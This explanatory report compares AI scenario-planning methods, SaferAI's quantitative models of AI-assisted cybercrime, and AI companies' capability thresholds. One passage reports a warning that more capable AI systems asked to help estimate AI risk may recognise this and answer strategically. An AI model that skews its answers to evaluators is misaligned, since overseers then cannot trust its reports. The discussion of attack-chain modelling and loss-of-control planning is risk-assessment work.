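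| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Global cooperation | Safety | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Five axes with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

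None of the five scenarios combines capable AI with much international cooperation. The scenario in which AI disappoints has the highest cooperation score, 3. GO-Science left out new British policy so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also left out largely benign or favourable futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act to reduce the risks and secure the benefits.

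That is reasonable for a stress test, but it limits what officials can learn. They could try out a proposed treaty only in worlds where countries barely cooperate. They also could not conclude that advanced AI was likely from the fact that three of the five scenarios score 4 or 5 for capability, because the voters chose futures they found instructive.

The second set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), corrects part of this. It keeps the method and adds a sixth axis, labour displacement, which the earlier set had mixed up with how widely people use AI. Its five scenarios follow three paths for AI capability. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and speeds up dramatically in "Take-Off". In "Augmented Growth", which the team added partly for balance, AI systems are mostly secure, allies share safety standards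 and the economy booms.

Users can make a balanced set of scenarios lopsided again by dropping some of them. The Department of Health and Social Care took the 2026 scenarios, treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its planners reasoned that advanced AI would exist whatever Britain did, and that they had to decide how to deploy it. They may be right, but they can't use these three scenarios to test what would happen to a hospital that redesigned its work around AI if progress then slowed.

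### One axis at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used a simpler design. Its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only how fast AI advances, which gives four scenarios from stalled to accelerated progress. The OECD says the scenarios draw on expert insights and its trial indicators of AI capability. Because only one parameter varies, there are no combinations to drop, but planners have to work out for themselves how each pace of progress would interact with other events, such as a trade war.

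The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adopts these scenarios and describes all four as plausible by 2030. In the first, "Progress stalls", AI systems in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they are still unreliable and usually need people to write detailed instructions and check the results. The stall comes after 2025 and could result from weaker returns to larger training runs, a shortage of computing power, a sharp drop in investment or a lack of new algorithms.

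The list of causes is probably more useful than the label "stalled", because a planner may need different precautions for each cause. "Plausible" can mean anything from a 5% chance to a 50% chance. Many readers will assume that four scenarios without probabilities are equally likely, as Schneider warned about the climate scenarios.

### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then kept the nine it considered most independent of one another. It excluded a global recession as too early in the chain of causes, and job losses as too late. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times as fast. Together they have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers.

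CFG then discarded four kinds of combination.

| Discarded combination | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to align very capable AI | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
| No automated AI research, and an escalating AI race between the US and China | Governments would not make AI such a priority without the gains from automated research |
| One developer a year ahead of all others, a narrow US lead over China, and no international safety agreement | The first two cannot both be true |
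| Powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse | Less relevant to policy, though not unlikely |

Together, these rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Automated AI research occurs in half of the original combinations, but in 168 of the remaining 210. If someone treated the remaining combinations as equally likely, the chance of automated research would rise from 50% to 80% without any new evidence.

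Some of the rules also remove more than CFG seems to have intended. Taken literally, the first excludes the present, since nobody yet has a reliable way to align very capable AI or has clearly automated AI research to that degree. The third excludes a combination that would be contradictory if the leading developer were American. But CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than one year, which includes being behind, so the rule also excludes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone. The coded version of the fourth rule excludes downloadable models with *weak* safeguards against misuse, which CFG meant to keep.

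These slips probably did little harm, because the team didn't follow the rules mechanically. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, then revised them with 20 outside experts. The first draft of the race scenario ended in open conflict between the United States and China. The experts argued that the two countries might instead settle into a long rivalry, so the scenario now has both endings.

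CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. To simplify the presentation for readers, CFG reduces the nine parameters to two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated AI development is. It acknowledges that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position on them is approximate. CFG chose not to give likelihoods so that readers would concentrate on the decisions that lead to each ending.

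All three organisations expect the pace of AI progress to matter a great deal, but their agreement is not independent. Hobbs and Docherty, the first two names on the OECD paper, both contributed to CFG's scenarios, and Hobbs also advised GO-Science on its 2026 set. CFG's experts also included Kokotajlo and Lifland from AI 2027. If this fairly small community has overlooked something, all the scenario sets could easily omit it too.

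### The older sets in late 2026

It is too early to judge these sets' descriptions of 2030, but some of their assumptions are already out of date. In the 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints", capabilities improve more slowly than many people expected and investors turn to other areas. By June 2026, GO-Science considered a conclusive disappointment unlikely. It cited METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate, which grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

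The office therefore raised the bottom of its scale, so a capability score of 1 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026. AI "Wild West" scored 3 for capability, while its nearest successor, Open Frontier, scores 1. An official who compared the two sets by their scores without knowing about this change might think that GO-Science had become more pessimistic about what AI could do.

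The access axis fits less well. Every scenario in the 2023 set scores either 1 (control by a few companies) or 5 (wide availability). In 2026 both descriptions are partly true. A few American and Chinese companies develop the most capable models, but GO-Science estimates that a downloadable model of equal ability follows about three months after a closed one. A single score can't show that this delay may matter a lot to a rival company but hardly at all to a police force worried about criminals.

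AI use is similarly hard to classify as high or low. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, but only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. The classification depends on which policy an official wants to test.

CFG finished its Plateau story in April 2025, and the early part is specific enough to check. In the story, money for huge data centres becomes harder to raise in late 2025, and progress has flattened further by late 2026. According to GO-Science, outside funding for AI companies actually rose by over 200% in 2025. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, which doesn't look like a plateau either. The story was more accurate in predicting that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026.

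One wrong scenario doesn't discredit a set, because most scenarios in any set have to be wrong. A more serious problem arises if events resemble a future that the planners rejected. CFG called a race between the United States and China unrealistic before AI could triple the speed of AI research. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and coding is only part of research. Yet GO-Science already describes "arms race" dynamics, with defence integration in the United States and a state-led drive for self-reliance in China.

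CFG's stricter definition of the race requires both governments to have large projects, for example with over $10 billion of investment, that aim at a decisive strategic advantage. It's debatable whether current programmes meet that test. But CFG filtered out the combination most relevant to an official who wants to know how the two powers might behave while AI research still depends on people.

### How the choice of scenarios can decide a policy

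Suppose a government is deciding how strongly to protect its water utilities against AI-assisted attacks. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of precautions and damage, in millions of pounds. The figures in brackets are the *regret*, which is how much more a policy costs than the best policy for that future.

| | Slow AI progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret in three futures | Fourth future | Largest regret in four futures |
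|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (65) | 65 | 120 (80) | 80 |
| Moderate action | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 60 (25) | **25** | 90 (50) | 50 |
| Strict action | 30 (30) | 25 (5) | 35 (0) | 30 | 40 (0) | **30** |

A cautious planner might choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. With the first three futures, that policy is moderate action, with a maximum regret of 25. A colleague then suggests a fourth future, in which progress is fast and anyone can download the attack tools. Strict action now has the smallest maximum regret, at 30 compared with 50 for moderate action. The choice has changed even though the costs in the first three futures are the same and nobody has said how likely the fourth is.

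Removing a future can have the same effect. If the planner drops slow progress from the original three because it is too benign to test policies well, the largest regret is 5 for strict action and 25 for moderate action. So a set without benign futures, like the one GO-Science wrote in 2023, will tend to favour expensive precautions if officials choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. GO-Science recommends its scenarios for stress-testing and does not prescribe this rule, but people given five scenarios may well look for the policy that does least badly across all of them.

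The rule gives the fourth future the same influence whether its chance is one in a million or one in two. With probabilities, the answer is less sensitive. Suppose the planner originally gives slow and steady progress 40% each and fast progress 20%. Moderate action then costs 24 on average and strict action 29. If the fourth future has a probability p, and the other three shrink in proportion, the two policies cost the same when

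24 × (1 − p) + 90 × p = 29 × (1 − p) + 40 × p

which gives p = 5/55, or about 9%. The government doesn't need an exact probability for the fourth future, only a view on whether it is above or below 9%. That is a much easier thing to argue about, although it still depends on the weights for the other three.

### Searching for the conditions under which a policy fails

In the example, a colleague happened to think of the fourth future. *Robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003, makes the search for such futures systematic. Analysts start with a policy they are considering and use a computer model to calculate its results under many combinations of parameter values. They mark the cases where the policy does unacceptably badly and look for a short description that fits most of them. Then they change the policy to address the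 weakness and repeat the search.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 simulated futures combine fast progress with downloadable attack tools, and that moderate action fails in 81 of those 100. If it fails in only 9 of the other 900, the combination covers 90% of the failures. The planner has found the fourth scenario by searching for futures in which moderate action fails, and knows which two parameters to watch. The other parameters may vary a lot without affecting the decision, so nobody has to agree on them.

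The analysts can still find only the failures that their parameters can describe. They also need a model that estimates the harm from each combination of parameter values. They could probably build a rough model for attacks on water utilities, but nobody has a credible one for a government losing control of an AI system.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the same principles with human ratings instead of a computer model. They choose scenarios for variety, regardless of likelihood. For each of four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks), they fix three yes-or-no axes in advance and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether it acts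 without human approval. They then rate how much each government capability, such as being able to shut down an AI service, would help in each scenario.

Mengesha and colleagues fix the axes first to avoid a problem that arose in American emergency planning. In the mid-2000s the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios and derived from them a list of capabilities the country should have. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism, and the list also favored capabilities for dealing with terrorism. If planners rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help, one that is useful only against terrorists can score 80%, while one that is useful only in the other three scenarios can score at most 20%, however often those disasters happen. They add that the scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

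Their own set is skewed too. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe. They found that every scenario could happen in at least two of the five worlds in GO-Science's 2026 set, but that most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. They acknowledge that giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral, because kinds of future with more scenarios in the set then count for more. Their axes do let a critic see which kinds of future they looked for, which is hard to see in a set that experts chose by vote.

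The pilot results are limited, since the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The team also used a language model to help draft the paper. Under most of the decision rules they tried, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. But when they counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%. A minister's spending priorities would therefore depend on whether the aim is to have capabilities that are useful in most scenarios or decisive in a few.

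### Observable triggers

These ratings can help a government decide what to prepare, but not when to pay for it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, in the RAND report on AI forecasting, argue that planners should decide in advance which observable events would make them change their plans. Language models drafted that report, so its details need careful checking, but the basic argument is sound because planners who don't know which future they are in can still agree on what evidence would show it.

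In the water example, the government could take moderate action now and move to strict action when AI systems pass a test of their ability to attack pump controls. It would have to decide beforehand which test to use and who judges the result. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block a joint response, as it has in climate negotiations.

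The trigger also has to come early enough. If downloadable models follow closed ones by about three months, a government that acts when a closed model first passes the test has about three months before anyone can download one that also passes. If strict protection takes a year to install, the government would need an easier test that AI systems are likely to pass at least nine months sooner.

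## Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

A government that plans to tighten its defences when an AI system passes a hacking test also needs to know how much more damage criminals could do with such a system. AI companies' capability thresholds link test results to safeguards without estimating this damage. In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for estimating it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

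The SaferAI team starts from a scenario, splits it into parameters and estimates the yearly damage if attackers get no real help from AI, which it calls the *baseline*. It then picks *key risk indicators*, measurements such as benchmark scores that serve as evidence about the parameters. Experts estimate what each parameter would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score, and a simulation combines their answers. The increase over the baseline is the *uplift*. The formula has the same four factors as the one for the water utility:

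expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

### Choosing nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe each attack by its attacker, target and type, using a five-level scale from RAND for the attackers. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they kept those that were realistic, common in past data and different from one another, and in which AI could be expected to make a noticeable difference.

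| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Tricking small firms into paying invoices to a false account |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data and threatening to publish it; stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Gangs of about ten with about $1 million | Knocking a firm's services offline; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
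| Leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of a regional power company; sabotage of a major power company |
| Top units of the strongest states | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer |

Under the last requirement, the team left out attacks where it expected AI to make little difference. Its later finding that AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios therefore isn't evidence that AI helps with most cybercrime.

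Estimates based on past data also leave out new kinds of attack. If nobody has ever tried an attack, the baseline number of actors is zero, so the estimated risk is zero whatever the multiplier. The team accepted this because it was looking only about 12 months ahead and expected new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total.

### When to stop splitting

The chance of success is the most complicated of the four factors, so Murray and colleagues broke it down in the most detail. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 broad objectives, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection.

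Smaller steps are easier to match to a specific test, and defenders can use them to see where an attack is easiest to stop. But an expert judging whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about how they might do it. Once the modeller lists specific routes, the estimate leaves out any that nobody thought of, as happened with the pruned fault trees. Experts may also picture different methods for each small step, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen.

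Murray and colleagues therefore kept splitting a step only until an expert could estimate each piece and the pieces covered all the ways AI might help. They avoided adding a step if

- its outcome would send the attackers down a different path,
- the attack could succeed without it,
- another step already covered the same way of failing, or
- they had data on how often the larger step succeeded but not on how attackers managed it.

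In the cybercrime models they also left a step whole if it nearly always succeeded, because splitting it could hardly change the result.

Attackers can complete some steps in more than one way. If they can try two independent routes, with chances of 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 58%. If they can try only one, the chance is at most 40%. Models of this type often include a "leak" term for unlisted routes, like Kaplan and Garrick's category "other". The SaferAI team set this term to zero for simplicity, which makes the estimated chance of success too low if attackers have routes the model omits.

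### A ransomware gang without AI

The team published one baseline in full, for gangs that lock small firms' files, steal copies and demand payment. It assumed ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. Nine steps, with chances between 50% and 90%, multiply to a 6.4% chance of success. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

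Ransom makes up only about a fifth of the cost. The team assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs another $650,000. These inputs are uncertain. Across firms of all sizes, the average ransom payment in the team's sources ranges from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, depending on the source and the year.

The team then checked whether the result was plausible. At these rates, each gang would collect $2.1 million a year, or about $210,000 per member before costs, which seemed reasonable for skilled criminals. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much, ransoms would total around $600 million a year, compared with one estimate of $813 million in actual payments in 2024. This is a useful check on the number of gangs, their attempts and their success rate together, but it doesn't test the recovery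 costs, which make up most of the damage.

A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer, and the team still worried that reviewers who are shown a finished model will stay too close to its numbers.

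### From test scores to parameters

A score is useful as a key risk indicator only if the best AI systems still fail a good part of the test. Murray and colleagues also wanted realistic tasks that they could rank by difficulty, and scoring that didn't depend on another AI system. They chose Cybench and BountyBench from two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has a similar number of real software flaws that people reported for rewards. It has no natural ranking, so a language model ranked the tasks and a specialist checked some of them.

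Experts then answered questions of roughly this form: if a gang had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve this task and every easier one, but none harder, how likely would the gang be to get into the network?

Real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the team used came from a system that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The team added up these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and those from 1 to 15 to 120, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had failed twelve of those and solved three much harder ones, so the experts were describing a system quite unlike the one tested.

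Some parameters also have little to do with the benchmark assigned to them. The team tied ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but admitted that ransoms probably depend little on AI's performance on either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the invoice fraud scenario, which depends on deception, had the largest uplift from current AI. The estimates were based on AI's skill at writing personalised emails, which may well be right, but no score on either benchmark supports it.

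It is unclear whether the two benchmarks can still distinguish the strongest systems. The scores in the models stop in October 2025, and they were rising fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 48% and 60%, depending on how one counts tasks that nobody ran. The models assign the same risk to all systems that solve every task, however much those systems differ. The estimate for a perfect score is then something like a minimum, and a planner would need harder tests and a new round of expert estimates.

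### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The nine worked only on the model of ransomware against small firms. The model had ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each one they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence in that range and their reasons. They then discussed their answers in an online session led by superforecasters and estimated everything again. This is a form of *Delphi study*, in which experts judge separately, compare reasons and revise.

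Much of their disagreement was about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in few new gangs, because the hard part of ransomware is being accepted by the larger groups that supply the software. Others expected new gangs to operate without those groups, especially in countries with weak policing. They agreed that AI could speed up the slowest technical work, but some doubted that gangs would want to attack more often, because doing so would attract more attention. A Cybench score can't settle these questions, because it doesn't measure how criminals organise themselves or how much risk they will accept.

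With only nine people, individual mistakes also matter. One expert's estimate for the case with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked all the uplift estimates for implausible values. The team compared the two methods on the ransomware model that both had estimated. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

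The quantities affect the total far more than the probabilities do. Multiplying five probabilities that are each 6% too low gives a product about 27% too low, while multiplying two quantities that are each 70% too low gives a product too low by a factor of 11. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. For current AI, the groups had rated slightly different tasks, but the experts' figures were also much higher for AI that solves both benchmarks, where the tasks were the same.

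The next table shows some of the language model's estimates. The figures in brackets are ranges that cover 90% of the simulated values.

| Parameter | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of running their own software there | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
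| Chance of locking the victim's files | 80% | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $700,000 ($280,000–$1.8 million) | $760,000 ($380,000–$1.5 million) |

The changes in the most likely values are small compared with the ranges. The number of gangs with current AI is uncertain by a factor of about 16, more than any single step in the attack. Better information about criminal groups might therefore improve this estimate more than another hacking benchmark would. More capable AI slightly lowers the most likely value in the third row. The team saw such reversals elsewhere, even though it had told the language model that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could.

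Murray and colleagues had tested the language model in other ways, and found, for example, that its estimates were nearly the same whichever of the two benchmarks it was given. But consistent estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten. Five characters played by one model also share its training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

The estimates are also somewhat circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score represented current AI. The model was in effect estimating the danger of a system with the same test results as itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise that they are helping to assess AI risk and answer strategically. The researchers also expect policymakers to trust AI estimates less than equally accurate human ones.

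But replacing the language model with people would take a lot of expert time. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and cybercrime, and few people know both.

### Two scenarios in which the risk fell

In the scenarios for ransomware against large firms and spying on a weapons manufacturer, the estimated risk was lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The first, taken from the language model's output, is that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. That could be true, though the output also included the caveat that the best attackers could probably limit the problem. The second is that the four factors are multiplied together, so small reductions compound. If a tool lowered each factor by 10%, expected damage would fall by about a third.

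The other reason is an artefact of the method. Many baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very high values. The language model often gave narrower and more even ranges for the same parameters with AI, and this lowers the average even if the best guess goes up. For quantities, the team calculated the average as

(lowest possible + 4 × most likely + highest possible) / 6

Here is an invented example for one quantity.

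| | Lowest possible | Most likely | Highest possible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 10 | 60 | 17 |
| With AI | 5 | 11 | 17 | 11 |

The estimator's best guess is that AI raises the quantity by 10%, but the average falls by about a third. If the same were true of the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage per success, multiplying the best guesses would give 33% more damage, and multiplying the averages 73% less.

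Murray and colleagues don't say how much of the fall each reason explains. They could find out by having the language model estimate the baseline range too, so that both ranges come from the same source, or by keeping the baseline's range and moving only the best guess. If the fall then disappeared, these models would provide little support for the claim that AI hinders skilled attackers.

The artefact probably affected other scenarios too. The team found that individual factors fell in the models of data theft, password theft and attacks that knock services offline, but increases in other factors offset those falls. The totals for these models may therefore understate the uplift.

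Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results could still help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took much the same position on the Reactor Safety Study in 1979. But the comparisons also need checking, because narrowing a range lowers the average most where the baseline was most lopsided, so the error differs between scenarios.

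One comparison uses logarithms to divide the change in each scenario among the four factors. If AI doubled the number of actors and tripled the chance of success, damage would rise sixfold, and the increase in actors would account for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of the change. No factor was the most important in every scenario, and the number of attempts was not the most important in any. The finding about attempts depends largely on the language model's prediction that attackers would hold back to avoid the police, and the human experts were divided on whether they would.

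The team had also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move up to larger victims. For ransomware, the number of gangs attacking small firms grew, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The large-firm ransomware model is also one of the two in which estimated risk fell. For power companies, the number of attackers grew more for the large target than for the small one, but successful attacks on it grew less. The results therefore don't clearly show whether AI would help attackers move up.

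### Thresholds and bands

Some decisions can be made without an estimate of damage in dollars. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with an earlier proposal from Jackson for determining whether an AI-assisted cyber threat crosses a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or an audit. The earlier proposal uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. For the water utilities, adding one "careless or careful" variable with arrows to all five steps would be enough to correct the estimate from 0.078 to 0.296.

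SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones in which benchmark scores feed into each parameter. Jackson's version includes defenders and their countermeasures, which SaferAI's models leave out. Murray and colleagues justified the omission by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assumed that attackers can get round any safeguards in the AI system, so a company can't use these models to estimate what its safeguards achieve.

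The extra detail requires many more probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and hardly any data exist to fill it. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact figures. Their method searches for hazards by working through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors then place each harmful scenario in broad bands for likelihood and severity, where each band can cover a factor of ten or more. For likelihood they use

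P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Bands make false precision harder, but the uncertainty in each factor still multiplies. If each of the three factors lies somewhere between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Bands can also hide changes that matter. If one band runs from $100 million to $1 billion a year, the ransomware estimate could rise from $102 million to $900 million and stay in the same band. That is precise enough for a planner choosing which of a hundred hazards to study first, but not for an insurer setting premiums.

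Murray and colleagues object that this search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own filters avoid that problem but may remove something important. An organisation could reasonably use the bands to search widely and then build detailed models of the few hazards that looked worst.

### Dependence and missing scenarios

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed the weaknesses of all these methods. Murray, Jackson and Wisakanto are among the authors, so this is not an outside review like the one Lewis led, although they are frank about the problems.

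Dependence between parameters is one of the hardest problems. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, according to the workshop paper. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating every relationship would add many new parameters, each with its own uncertainty, and could make the total less reliable. This is a good argument for models with few parameters.

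At least one of SaferAI's cybercrime models, the ransomware model, has ten parameters and therefore 45 pairs, like the larger example. The models account for some of the dependence between parameters. In each run, the simulation picks one expert and takes every value from that expert's ranges, which keeps pessimistic answers together. Doing this with Carlsmith's reviewers made a twofold difference. Experts also estimate each step assuming that the previous step succeeded.

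The product is correct if an expert takes that wording to mean that every earlier step succeeded, but it can still be too low if she considers only the step immediately before. For the water utilities, the second reading gives 0.6 × 0.75⁴, or 0.19, which is better than 0.078 but still well below 0.296.

The models also leave out the link between the number of actors and their chance of success, though better odds should attract more criminals. Suppose the number of gangs is equally likely to be 5 or 15, their chance of success is equally likely to be 4% or 12%, and each gang makes one attempt. If the number of gangs and their chance of success are unrelated, the average number of successes is 0.8. If the higher number of gangs always occurs with the higher chance of success, the average is 1.0, a quarter more.

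Another weakness is that nine scenarios can't include every way to commit cybercrime with AI, so their combined damage is closer to a lower bound than to a total. Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound is good enough for comparing defences. It is much less suitable for showing that a system is safe, because a low figure may only mean that the worst scenario is missing. A regulator could therefore use a high estimate as a reason to act, but shouldn't approve deployment just because the estimate is low.

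Adding detail to the scenarios won't fix this. Workshop participants doubted that the available data could support more complex models, and the paper warns that finer detail may give "a false sense of accuracy". It suggests building several simple models with different assumptions. If two models give different damage estimates but both rank one defence above another, a planner has some reason to choose the higher-ranked one. That reason is weaker if the models use the same benchmarks and the same language model, because they could easily agree as a result of a shared mistake.

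### Checking the models against losses

Nobody has yet compared the estimated uplift with AI's actual effect on cybercrime, and Jackson and colleagues count validation among the least developed parts of the field. Modellers can test whether a result changes a lot when they vary one input, or whether the same parameters remain the most important when they consult different experts. These tests can show that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

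Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make it possible to catch mistakes. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded losses don't change, the model needs correcting. Smaller errors would be hard to see, since the average ransom payment in surveys by the security company Sophos rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in another. Incident reports also rarely record whether attackers used AI, and as more criminals use it routinely, there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with.

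Losses also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups, in February 2024. The gangs that worked with it collected about $30,000 per payout that year and about $5,000 the next. Even if AI had doubled the number of attacks on small firms over the same period, a planner looking only at these gangs' earnings would have seen a fall.

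## Capability levels used as stand-ins for harm

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can measure the losses it causes. Most companies therefore rely on capability thresholds rather than estimating damage as SaferAI does. The capability level stands in for harm, much as core damage frequency does for a reactor. Doctors have used such stand-ins for decades, and some of their mistakes are useful for judging AI thresholds.

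### OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two levels for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
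| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

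A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing it.

To assess a model's capability level, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a given level. If the results are unclear, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. A group of company leaders then judges the model based on all the evidence. The method depends on how well test scores indicate ability and how well ability indicates harm.

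The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's reports on individual models call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could develop a new weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19 by using the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

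Both companies compare their models with the tools available in a fixed past year, 2021 for OpenAI's High level and 2023 for CB-2. If they compared each new model with the one before it, each would look harmless.

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company would also count the threshold as met if it observed or expected AI progress at double the normal rate and automation was plausibly a major cause.

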